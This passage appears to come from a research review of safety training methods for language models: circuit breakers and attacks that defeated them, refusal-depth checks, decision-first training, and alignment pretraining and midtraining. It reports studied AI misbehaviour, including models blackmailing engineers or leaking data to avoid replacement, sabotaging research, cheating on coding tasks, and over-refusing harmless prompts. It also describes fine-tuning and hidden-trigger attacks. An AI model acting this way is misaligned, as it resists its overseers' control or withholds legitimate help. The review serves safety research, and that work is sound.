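One of the nine attacks changes the numbers that represent the input tokens, without needing real words that produce them. Zou and colleagues reported a 9.6% success rate for it against the new Llama-3. A month later, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100% against circuit-breaker models with a few simple changes to the attack. This refutes the claim of worst-case robustness. It is weaker evidence about the risk from ordinary users, who can only send text, and Schwinn acknowledged that the result might not carry over to more realistic threats.

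The 2026 paper *ShallowDefend* tested X-Boundary, a newer method of the same family, against attacks spread over several messages. It worked well on Llama-3.1-8B but much less well on Qwen3-8B, where it had no effect at first. The term that preserves harmless states measured raw distance, and Qwen3's internal numbers are so much larger than Llama's that this term overwhelmed the loss's other term. X-Boundary improved on Qwen3 only after the researchers rescaled that term and added training data. The circuit-breaker loss also combines a cosine with a raw distance, so it may need similar adjustment for each model.

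Any-Depth Alignment uses what the model already represents about its own reply, without changing the model's weights. Chat software inserts a short marker before each of the assistant's replies, and safety training has taught models to start refusing right after it. Zhang and colleagues insert the marker again partway through a reply. In the first version, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation about every 100 tokens, adds the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original reply. In the second version, a linear classifier uses the model's internal state at the marker to predict whether the reply is harmful, so the model doesn't have to write any extra tokens.

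The team trained the classifiers on 30,000 conversations, two-thirds of them harmless, and they were more than 99.5% accurate on new examples. Classifiers that read the state at the reply's latest token instead of at the marker did considerably worse, so the marker seems to gather the information. Given 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the original Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four benchmarks. Recovery training raised this to between 47% and 61%, repeating the marker raised it to between 79% and 94%, and the classifier raised it to nearly 100%. Repeating the marker also brought Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate back above 95% after 500 tokens.

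This result weakens the case that retraining is the only way to extend safety past the first words of a reply. A company that runs its own model can add the check, which takes about 25 milliseconds each time, however long the reply is. But the classifier requires access to the model's internal states, some harmful text may reach the user before a check, and anyone running the model themselves can switch the checks off.

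### Putting the decision before the reply

*ShallowDefend* has the model write an assessment of the user's intent, then a label such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and only then its answer. It trains the model by reinforcement learning on conversations, half of them harmless and half in which an attacker gradually works toward a harmful request.

One version of the reward doesn't need a judge model. The researchers know in advance whether each conversation is harmful, so the model earns 1 if its final label is correct and it then writes a reply, and 0 otherwise. Without the second condition, it could earn the full reward on harmful conversations by writing REFUSE and stopping. In the other version, a separate model judges the final reply, and the model being trained may also redirect the user to something safe.

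The next table gives the average share of safe replies on five sets of multi-turn attacks, together with refusals on XSTest and XSB, two sets of harmless prompts that look suspicious.

| Model and method | Safe replies | XSTest refused | XSB refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| X-Boundary | 86.3% | 16.8% | 50.3% |
| Decision training, label reward | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
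| Decision training, judge reward | 92.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| X-Boundary | 64.6% | 18.8% | 49.1% |
| Decision training, label reward | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Decision training, judge reward | 87.6% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The paper describes the drawback as "somewhat higher over-refusal", which is too mild. With the label reward, Qwen3 refused more than half of the harmless XSB prompts, over three times as many as before.

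The protection does seem to come from the decision. Removing the label from the format made Llama less safe than the original against human-written attacks, even though the assessment stayed. When the researchers forced the label to be COMPLY, the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained ones remained much safer than them, so training had strengthened the reply as well as the choice of label. Training had less effect later in the reply. When the researchers forced REFUSE and then supplied the start of a harmful answer, protection faded gradually in Llama and quickly in Qwen3. This would matter little on a service that lets users write only their own messages, which is the setting the method is meant for.

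### Retraining a deeper model

Deeper safety training offers some protection when a customer fine-tunes a model on harmless data. After training on chat summaries, Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained Llama-2 answered 2.1% of harmful requests, against 23.4% for the original. Deliberate attacks still succeeded more than half the time, with rates of 55.2% after training on harmful examples, 53.9% after training on the obedient-agent data, and 80.0% with the hidden trigger. The original model's rates were higher in every case, but the difference would not deter an attacker.

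Even the benefit under harmless training may be limited to the start of a reply. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a recovery-trained Gemma-2 on everyday instructions, and after 50 steps its refusal rate when given 100 tokens of a harmful answer fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had tested their retrained models with plain requests, so both results could hold if harmless training preserves refusal at the start of a reply but removes the ability to turn back later.

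The classifier in Any-Depth Alignment was much more durable. It still caught more than 99% of harmful replies after 1,000 steps of harmless training, and around 90% in Gemma-2 after harmful training. Fine-tuning had changed what the model wrote without erasing the internal signs that the text was harmful. A company that offers fine-tuning and keeps control of the finished model can therefore use the classifier to check every customer's version.

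### Unfamiliar attacks and unfamiliar situations

The evidence on new attacks is mixed. Recovery training helped Llama-2 against suffixes and varied sampling, but did almost nothing for Gemma-2 against AutoDAN, which rewrites harmful prompts automatically and succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained model and 92% against the original. The model may never have treated these requests as ones to refuse, in which case more training to stop partway through a harmful reply would not help.

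*ShallowDefend* did better here. Three of its five test sets used kinds of attack absent from training, and the safe-reply rate rose on all three. On the hardest, a set of jailbreaks written by people, Llama's rate rose from 38.0% to 58.5% or 71.1%, depending on the reward. But the attacks followed fixed scripts and did not adapt to the new defence.

None of these experiments tests the purchasing agent that withholds a safety report to meet its savings target. Recovery training requires a harmful answer for the model to learn to interrupt, and the label reward requires conversations that somebody has already sorted into harmful and harmless, so neither is designed for a problem that developers have not foreseen. Zou and colleagues applied circuit breakers to agents and report far fewer harmful actions, but only when someone was trying to make the agents cause harm. Greater token depth may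 still improve conduct in situations like the purchasing agent's, but these experiments provide no evidence that it does.

### The cost in refusals and ability

General ability suffers little in most of these studies. Recovery training lowered Llama-2's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 51.8% to 49.5%, and Bach and colleagues' method changed general knowledge test scores by less than a percentage point. But such figures can understate the loss. The *ShallowDefend* models also kept their general scores, but the team ran those tests as plain text, outside the chat format in which the safety training takes effect. In conversation, Llama's quality score fell from 6.20 to 5.86 or 5.21 out of 10, while Qwen3's rose.

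Refusals of harmless requests are the larger drawback, and the studies measure them unevenly. Zhang and colleagues write that recovery training increases them substantially, yet in their results Gemma-2's refusals on XSTest fell slightly, from 14.0% to 12.8%. Their classifier flagged only 0.4% of the same prompts, but that figure excludes the refusals Gemma-2 already made. Zou and colleagues included XSTest in the text that circuit-breaker training was meant to leave unchanged, so it was not an independent test of their models. Bach and colleagues' main results do not measure refusals of harmless requests, so it is hard to tell how much of their gain comes from the model becoming more reluctant to answer.

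## Teaching values in pretraining and midtraining data

Some researchers try to change what a model learns about AI systems before post-training starts. They hope this will help in cases like the purchasing agent that withholds a safety report, where the model has no request to refuse and no example from its developers to follow. Training on documents about well-behaved AI systems can change how a model acts in situations that its later training didn't cover. The size of the effect varies widely between experiments, and a small amount of contrary training can undo much of it.

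### Falling back on the prior

Base models are trained on a great deal of fiction, news and argument about AI systems, including many stories in which these systems deceive people or resist being shut down. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad conduct that a base model tends to produce when a prompt casts it as a particular character, such as an AI assistant. The hypothesis is that post-training replaces this prior in the situations it covers, and that the model falls back on the prior elsewhere. If the prior comes partly from stories about dangerous AI, those stories could help produce the behaviour they describe, which the paper calls self-fulfilling misalignment.

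Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's investigation of why its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of the safety training for these models consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the tests gave the model tools and let it act alone. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the hypothesis, since safety training had shaped a character called Claude, but the rate was still quite high when the AI was named Claude.

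Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether post-training had taught the bad behaviour. They think this is unlikely, partly because the models they tested became more aligned during further reinforcement learning. However, that experiment used only harmlessness training tasks, so it can't rule out that training for other abilities had contributed.

A stronger claim is that models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour whenever someone trains them further. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, because a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment dataset and $D_3$ a small amount of new data, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the first two.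 Their theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|},\quad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the new data grows, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens roughly $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. If there is a thousand times as much pretraining data, the alignment data loses out about a thousand times as fast. The proof assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. It also treats the model as fitted to all three datasets together, although developers train on them one after another.

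In a more direct test, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety scores dropped faster and ended lower. The drop then slowed, which they attribute to the models nearing their pretraining behaviour. The drop was steeper in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

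A second experiment used copies of a model saved at successive points in fine-tuning. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in every comparison, for instance 0.159 against 0.202 for Llama2-7B on everyday instructions. For safety data the gaps were often tiny, such as 0.242 against 0.244 for Llama2-13B. The two copies in each comparison were also trained on different answers, and one set may simply have been easier to predict.

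These results make reversion plausible but don't establish that pretraining is the best place to teach values. The theorem favours the larger dataset, and documents about AI conduct will always be a small part of pretraining data.

### When to add safety data

Researchers used pretraining for safety before the current interest in AI characters. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) built people's preferences into pretraining. Its models, with around 100 million parameters, produced less toxic text than fine-tuned ones. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini et al., 2025) rewrote harmful web text to explain the danger, turned the worst examples into conversations that end in a refusal, and added a special tag to harmful passages. The resulting models kept more of their safety after fine-tuning on harmless data.

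Both projects applied their changes from the start of pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the data from *Safety Pretraining* to test whether a later start would work better. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety data at the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or not at all. Until the safety data was introduced, each model saw only text they had classed as safe.

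The best time to start adding safety data depended on how the researchers generated text from the finished model. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models and assistants started receiving safety data after 20% or 60% of training. After harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, 20% was best. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, perhaps because it had learned too little about harmful content to recognise it.

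The other way of generating text, SafeBeam, keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discards the half to which the model assigns the highest probability of leading to the harmful-content tag. It usually worked best when the tags had been present from the start of training, which gave the model longer to learn what they mean. But against optimised suffixes, it worked better when the tags were introduced 20% or 60% of the way through.

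Models that got safety data earlier also saw more of it in total, so the study doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently make a model safer, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own. However, they measured responses to harmful requests, not how an AI agent behaves when pursuing a goal.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

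Tice and colleagues tested the alignment prior directly by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models and varying only the text about AI in their training data. They first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles and textbooks about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned but useful to an AI with goals of its own. In one question, a model designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own values while having it appear obedient.

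For the 2,671 questions based on articles, other language models then wrote thousands of documents apiece, including news stories, research papers and film plots. In one set of documents the AI chooses the aligned action, and in the other the misaligned one. The researchers added one set or the other to a model's training data, making up about 1% of the text. They left the textbook questions out of this process to test whether any effect would carry over to them.

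| What the base model read | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The first and third models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so they had little overall preference. Documents about misaligned AI also made no difference on the textbook questions.

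All the models then went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by preference training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary web text. It was also the most aligned model without this prompt. However, the model that had read about misaligned AI also ended up more aligned than the ordinary one, contrary to a simple theory of self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

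The documents also worked when added late in training. Adding 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of base training led to a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when about ten times as many tokens were spread over all of training. Developers can therefore try the method on a base model they already have. The result also weakens any explanation that relies on the sheer volume of pretraining data.

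The average score on seven tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points. Some individual losses were larger. The model given the documents throughout training dropped from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on questions about everyday physical situations. Because pretraining is expensive, the team did only one run per condition and could not tell how much of the decline was due to chance.

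The method did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrowly unsafe data makes it misbehave much more widely. It therefore offers limited protection against someone who retrains the model, even though Tice and colleagues found that the alignment prior survived harmless further training.

### The same documents in a larger model

The main weakness of this evidence is that the test asked models to pick the better of two written options, which is much easier than noticing a problem during a long task and giving up a goal because of it. The textbook questions used the same format and covered similar subjects, so they show only that the effect extends to similar cases. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that their models were too small for realistic tests with tools.

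OpenAI tried to fill the gap in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), using a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents, another on the same number of misaligned ones, and a third on neither. They then gave all three the same reasoning training in mathematics, coding and question answering.

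On the original two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than before. On most of the chat tests, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy trained without extra documents. On the tests with agents, which covered secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, among other things, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. More reinforcement learning had a larger effect than either set of documents.

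If stories of misbehaving AI help about as much as stories of good conduct, the model is probably not just copying the characters it reads about. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of story may make alignment more prominent, so that the model learns good behaviour more easily later. That would also explain the odd result Tice and colleagues found after post-training.

The experiment doesn't refute the general approach. It used about 340 million tokens of a single kind of document, and it left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. A method meant to help safety training generalise might not work without any safety training.

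### Model spec midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, combine documents and safety training more deliberately. A model spec is a written description of how a developer wants its model to behave, and why. Their method has four steps:

1. Write the spec.
2. Use a language model to produce many different documents that discuss it.
3. Train the base model on these documents.
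4. Fine-tune it on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec describes.

Fine-tuning shows the model what to do, and the documents give the reasons. The reasons matter because the same examples can support several explanations. An assistant that says it prefers cream cheese to Brie, for instance, may value things that are cheap and easy to find, or it may favour things associated with America.

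Li and colleagues wrote one spec for each explanation and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each spec. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese preferences. The first copy tended to prefer affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political and cultural questions.

An idealised learner would do the same. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that the assistant values affordability, $U$ the hypothesis that it favours America, and $D$ the cheese data. By Bayes' rule,

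$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(U\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(U)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid U)}$$

Both hypotheses predict the cheese data equally well, so the last fraction is 1 and the data doesn't change the odds. The documents can determine which hypothesis is more likely by changing the first fraction on the right. Neural networks don't follow this rule exactly, but it shows when midtraining should have the most influence.

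The more serious test measured agentic misalignment. A model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent the replacement. The spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations, each with a single reply.

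| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions | Qwen3-32B, harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Training on spec documents alone did far worse. Training on the documents and then fine-tuning without written reasoning also beat fine-tuning with written reasoning but no documents. The transfer from short conversations to an agent with tools is impressive. But the spec addressed self-preservation, which was the temptation in the test, so the result doesn't show that a general spec would help with dangers its writers hadn't anticipated.

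The advantage also shrank as Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with reasoning needed about ten times as many examples to do as well without the documents as with them. With the largest datasets, both versions were close to zero misalignment, so the test was too easy to reveal any remaining difference. For a developer with plenty of good reasoning data, the documents may mainly save effort.

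The researchers also used the method to compare ways of writing a spec. They took five rules and added either explanations of the values behind them or more detailed subrules of about the same total length. Both versions reduced misalignment. Qwen2.5-32B twisted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases with the five rules alone, 12% with the subrules added, and 2% with the explanations added.

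### Teaching Claude why

Kutasov and colleagues report similar work on Anthropic's own models. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations very similar to their tests, which tempt a model to blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting such temptations reduced the average rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

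This success was partly misleading, because a developer who looked only at the original tests would have thought the problem was solved. Training on data so similar to the tests lowered the measured rate, but did not reduce misalignment on broader automated audits that the training had not targeted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received some of this training, almost never committed blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received this training.

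Training on ethical advice generalised better. In these examples, a user faces a dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives careful advice in line with Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. Three million tokens of advice worked as well on the tests as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests, and the resulting model did better on the broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the misalignment rate was 19%.

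The advice was in chat conversations used for fine-tuning, so its success is evidence for teaching reasons, but not for teaching them early. Post-training may also produce broad improvements in other ways. OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* describes gains that extended beyond the subjects used in training.

Another part of Anthropic's work supports teaching values earlier in training. The team trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well, then on ordinary conversations. With a large set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described situations as ordinary as a difficult conversation. Documents also taught the content of the constitution better than the same material rewritten as chat.

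These gains persisted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues compared versions of a smaller Claude model trained with and without the constitution documents, and those trained with them stayed ahead throughout. OpenAI had found that the effects of its documents mostly faded, possibly because its reinforcement learning was for reasoning and included no safety training, whereas Anthropic's rewarded harmless behaviour. Whether the effects of early documents last may depend on whether later training supports them.

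Much of this evidence is Anthropic's account of its own models, judged by its own tests, and outsiders can't retrain those models to check. The company says it has applied the methods to every main Claude model since Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the agentic misalignment tests. It changed other parts of its safety training in the same period, so the controlled experiments are better evidence than the released models' results. Kutasov and colleagues say the methods do not replace good reinforcement learning, and they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

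### Independent tests and conflicting examples

Li and colleagues released some of their trained models, and Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) reran the agentic misalignment test on them in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They confirmed the large benefit for Qwen2.5-32B, where misaligned behaviour fell from 47.9% to 3.3% when spec documents came before the fine-tuning. For Qwen3-32B it fell from 14.0% to 10.7%, a much smaller gain than the original result suggested.

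The cheese experiment was less reliable. Baines and colleagues repeated it as closely as they could with six models. They wanted to separate the general effect of reading pro-American documents from the effect that Li and colleagues had claimed, in which the documents change what a model learns from the cheese data. If $T$ is the strength of the value in the final model, $M$ stands for midtraining and $F$ for fine-tuning on cheese, the second effect is

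$$T(+M,+F)-T(-M,+F)-T(+M,-F)+T(-M,-F)$$

This is zero if midtraining adds the same amount whether or not the cheese data follows. It was clearly above zero in six of twelve cases and marginally above zero in one more. In Llama, the model family used in the original experiment, it appeared for the pro-American spec but not for affordability.

Baines and colleagues also built their own test, with models of up to 110 billion parameters. In it, a model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world and can either follow a charter of fair rules or choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured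 the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

Bayes' rule makes this seemingly extreme fragility less surprising. The other 98% of the examples fit both motives, so they provide no evidence about which is right, while the cheapest-crew rule fits every example. Suppose a charter-following dispatcher would break the charter in one conflict out of a hundred, and a profit-seeking one in ninety-nine. Each example in which the dispatcher breaks the charter then divides the odds in favour of the charter motive by 99, and three of them nearly cancel odds of a million to one. The prior should give way to this evidence, since its role is to determine what the learner does when evidence is missing.

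Reversed fine-tuning examples are still a serious problem for safety, because real post-training will contain some examples or rewards that favour the wrong motive. Midtraining gave partial protection in the agentic misalignment test. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the fine-tuning examples for Qwen2.5-32B, misalignment rose from 6% to 31% in the model midtrained on the spec documents, but reached 65% without them. With 20% reversed, even the model midtrained on the documents was back to its original level.

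Midtraining also carried over only weakly to rules that the fine-tuning examples did not require. In another version, the documents described seven charter rules but the fine-tuning examples required only five. Midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and Gemma-3-27B's from 26% to 37%. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone applying them. These results matter for the purchasing agent because the hope was that a model could learn a principle from a description and apply it where it had seen no example.

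Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, in a simple fictional setting, and they expect leading companies to have better methods than the public ones used in the study. Still, a failure to teach the documents probably doesn't explain their results, because after the 164 conflicting examples the model discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before. In a related experiment, a Gemma model trained by reinforcement learning sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew.

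## The cost of moving safety research into pretraining

Testing a safety method in pretraining costs far more than testing one on a finished model. Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 on the ten-example attack that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, whereas each model in the *Alignment Pretraining* study would cost about $90,000 to train at October 2026 prices. Adding the study's documents only at the very end of pretraining cuts the cost of an experiment to roughly $1,000. But such an experiment can't show whether adding them earlier would have worked better, and the evidence on that conflicts.

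### Why the experiments are slow

Researchers who study fine-tuning can start every experiment from the same finished model. A change to the pretraining data affects everything the model learns afterwards, so each version of the data needs its own training run. Runs that differ only from some point onwards can share the part before it. If $C$ is the cost of a full run, and branch $i$ splits off after a fraction $f_i$ of training, the total cost is

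$$C\Bigl(1+\sum_i(1-f_i)\Bigr)$$

In the timing study by Sam and colleagues, the model that never received safety data can serve as the shared run from which the other models branch. Introducing safety data at 0%, 20% and 60% of pretraining then adds 1, 0.8 and 0.4 of a full run, so the comparison needs at least 3.2 full runs.

Manifund's 2026 funding proposal *Exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining* itemises the computing time for a project that would apply four safety methods at several points in the pretraining of a 3-billion-parameter model. The unit is the H200 hour, an hour's use of one H200, an Nvidia chip for training AI models. Applying the methods takes 1,600 hours, but finishing pretraining afterwards takes 160,000. A smaller preliminary study, testing and a margin for failed runs bring the total to 247,500 hours. Doing each pretraining run once instead of twice would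 halve the total.

Training a model twice on the same data can produce different behavior if the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights, changes. A second run helps measure this variation, but few pretraining studies can afford one. The error bars in *Alignment Pretraining* show how much the answers varied across eight versions of each prompt, and those of Sam and colleagues show variation between samples of text from the same model. Neither shows how much the results would change if the researchers trained the model again.

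Researchers also have to post-train each model before they can judge the method. Tice and colleagues added their documents about well-behaved AI at three different times and measured how often each model chose the misaligned action, before and after post-training.

| When the model read the documents | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 9.2% | 13.2% |
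| During midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| In a short extra stage after midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Anyone who stopped at the base models would have ranked the first option last. After post-training it came first.

Slow experiments also make mistakes harder to correct. In an early version that Tice and colleagues posted for comment, harmless further training largely reversed the gains from post-training in two of the four models. They found no such reversal in the revised study, which used more documents and about six times as much further training. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell whether the new set-up or chance made the difference.

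### The bill for one study

Tice and colleagues say a full run, including post-training, takes about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100s, an older Nvidia chip. Full runs for all four of their main conditions would therefore take about 80,000 GPU-hours. The team reused a base model from an earlier project for one of these conditions, but also trained a fifth model from scratch on the aligned documents and web text stripped of most discussion of AI.

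They assumed a price of $1.75 an hour, which gives $35,000 for each model and $140,000 for four. That price is out of date. Nebius, a company that rents out computing power, announced that it would raise its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on October 1, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At $4.50, one model costs $90,000 and four cost $360,000. A team with a long contract or donated computing time would pay less, but prices have risen across the market. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 prices rose 35% during 2026 and H200 prices rose 160%. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the price of one-year H100 rentals had risen 40% by the spring, and attributed the rise to demand for coding agents and open models, and to newly funded AI companies buying capacity.

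Increases in GPU rental prices can leave a grant budget too small. The Manifund applicants budgeted $742,500, assuming an H200 would cost $3.00 an hour. At Nebius's new price of $5.40, the same plan would cost about $1.34 million.

How long a run takes depends on how many chips a team can use at once. Tice and colleagues had a cluster of 256, which can complete 20,000 H100 hours of work in a little over three days. A single server with eight chips would take more than three months. Compute grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens, so a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would need about two million H100 hours, or $9 million at Nebius's price.

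### Adding the documents late

The last row of the table describes a much cheaper experiment. Tice and colleagues took a base model already trained on 550 billion tokens and trained it on one billion more, half from documents about aligned AI and half repeated from midtraining. That is about 0.2% of the total, so if cost scales with tokens, this stage takes about 36 H100 hours and costs about $160. They describe the stage as the final 1% of base training, but by their own token counts 1% would be about 5.5 billion tokens. That would take about 200 hours and cost about $900, still far less than the $90,000 for a full run.

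At this scale, post-training is the main expense. The supervised fine-tuning used about four billion tokens, which would take roughly 145 H100 hours by the same proportion, and preference training took five hours on six newer B200 chips. At Nebius's prices, the late stage and both kinds of post-training cost about $1,100 in total, roughly an eightieth of the cost of training a model from scratch. This excludes the cost of writing and testing the documents, which a researcher has to pay either way.

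Researchers can repeat training runs when each one needs less compute. In its agentic misalignment tests of model spec midtraining, Anthropic used 41 million tokens of spec documents and reports results averaged over four training seeds. One pass over that much text with a 32-billion-parameter model would take about five H100 hours, if the chips ran as efficiently as they did for Tice and colleagues.

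The point in training at which an experiment is cheapest to run may not be the best point for a developer to intervene. Further training often weakens abilities that a model has already learned, so developers may want to reserve the final steps for the abilities they care about most. In Tice and colleagues' discussion with readers, one of the team called those steps "fairly expensive real estate" and gave this as a reason to add alignment documents earlier.

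### What the shortcut can show

After post-training, the gap between inserting the documents in the late stage and inserting them throughout was only two percentage points, small enough that prompt wording alone could account for it. But the result for midtraining only, 24.2%, is hard to explain if late insertion is just a slightly weaker form of early insertion. The midtraining model saw about as many of the documents as the late-stage model, and saw them earlier, yet it did much worse. Chance differences between runs or an interaction with the rest of the midtraining data could explain this.

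Other evidence favours an early start. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, 2026) describes models of up to 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, that learned an AI character's values from the start of pretraining. Models trained on this material only at the end followed their constitution less closely and made less aligned choices in moral dilemmas. The advantage of starting early also grew with the amount of pretraining. If that trend continues, experiments that add the material late will underestimate the benefit most in the largest models, which matter most for safety.

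The two studies differ in their documents, post-training and tests, so both results could be right. Minder found that the early advantage depended on "persona binding", a step that ties the assistant's identity to the character from pretraining, which Tice and colleagues did not include. Timing can also affect ordinary abilities. Sam and colleagues' models answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly when they received safety data from the start, compared with 5.8% when they received it after 60% of training. Chance could account for some of this difference.

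A late-insertion experiment can show that certain documents change a model's behaviour and that the change survives later training. It can also compare different documents with little compute. It gives much weaker evidence about what the same documents would do if they were included from the start of pretraining, especially when it finds no effect. OpenAI found no significant average effect on agents, which is a good reason to doubt that adding documents of that kind late is enough, but a weaker reason to doubt safety interventions in pretraining as a whole.

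Researchers who train a small model from scratch control everything it reads, but the model is too weak for realistic tests with tools. Researchers outside the large companies therefore mostly have to choose between a weak model whose training they fully control and a stronger one for which they control only the last part of training.

### Who can run these experiments

The leading developers face the fewest constraints because they have the base models, data and post-training methods of the systems they sell. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested alignment documents on their own models.

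Outside these companies, much of the public work involves Geodesic Research, the small British non-profit that led *Alignment Pretraining*. It uses Isambard, a supercomputer with about 5,000 GH200 chips that serves UK research organisations. It also has a compute partnership with the UK government's AI Security Institute and expects a grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. In an earlier funding request, Geodesic valued the institute's contribution for the first quarter of 2026 at about $500,000 in H100 time. That would pay for about fourteen full runs at the price Tice and colleagues assumed, but only five at Nebius's October price. Geodesic nevertheless named staffing, not compute, as the bottleneck in the request.

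Academics can gain access by collaborating. University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* describes a study of constitutional principles in midtraining led by the doctoral student Desiree Cho, with two members of Geodesic Research among her co-authors.

Open models help groups without a supercomputer. Geodesic Research now works mostly with Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters that it considers roughly as capable as o4-mini. Only 12 billion of those parameters are active for each token, so training it takes less than twice as much computation per token as training the 6.9-billion-parameter models did, although it needs more chips to hold its weights. Young describes researchers midtraining a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in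 a special mode marked by a new token.

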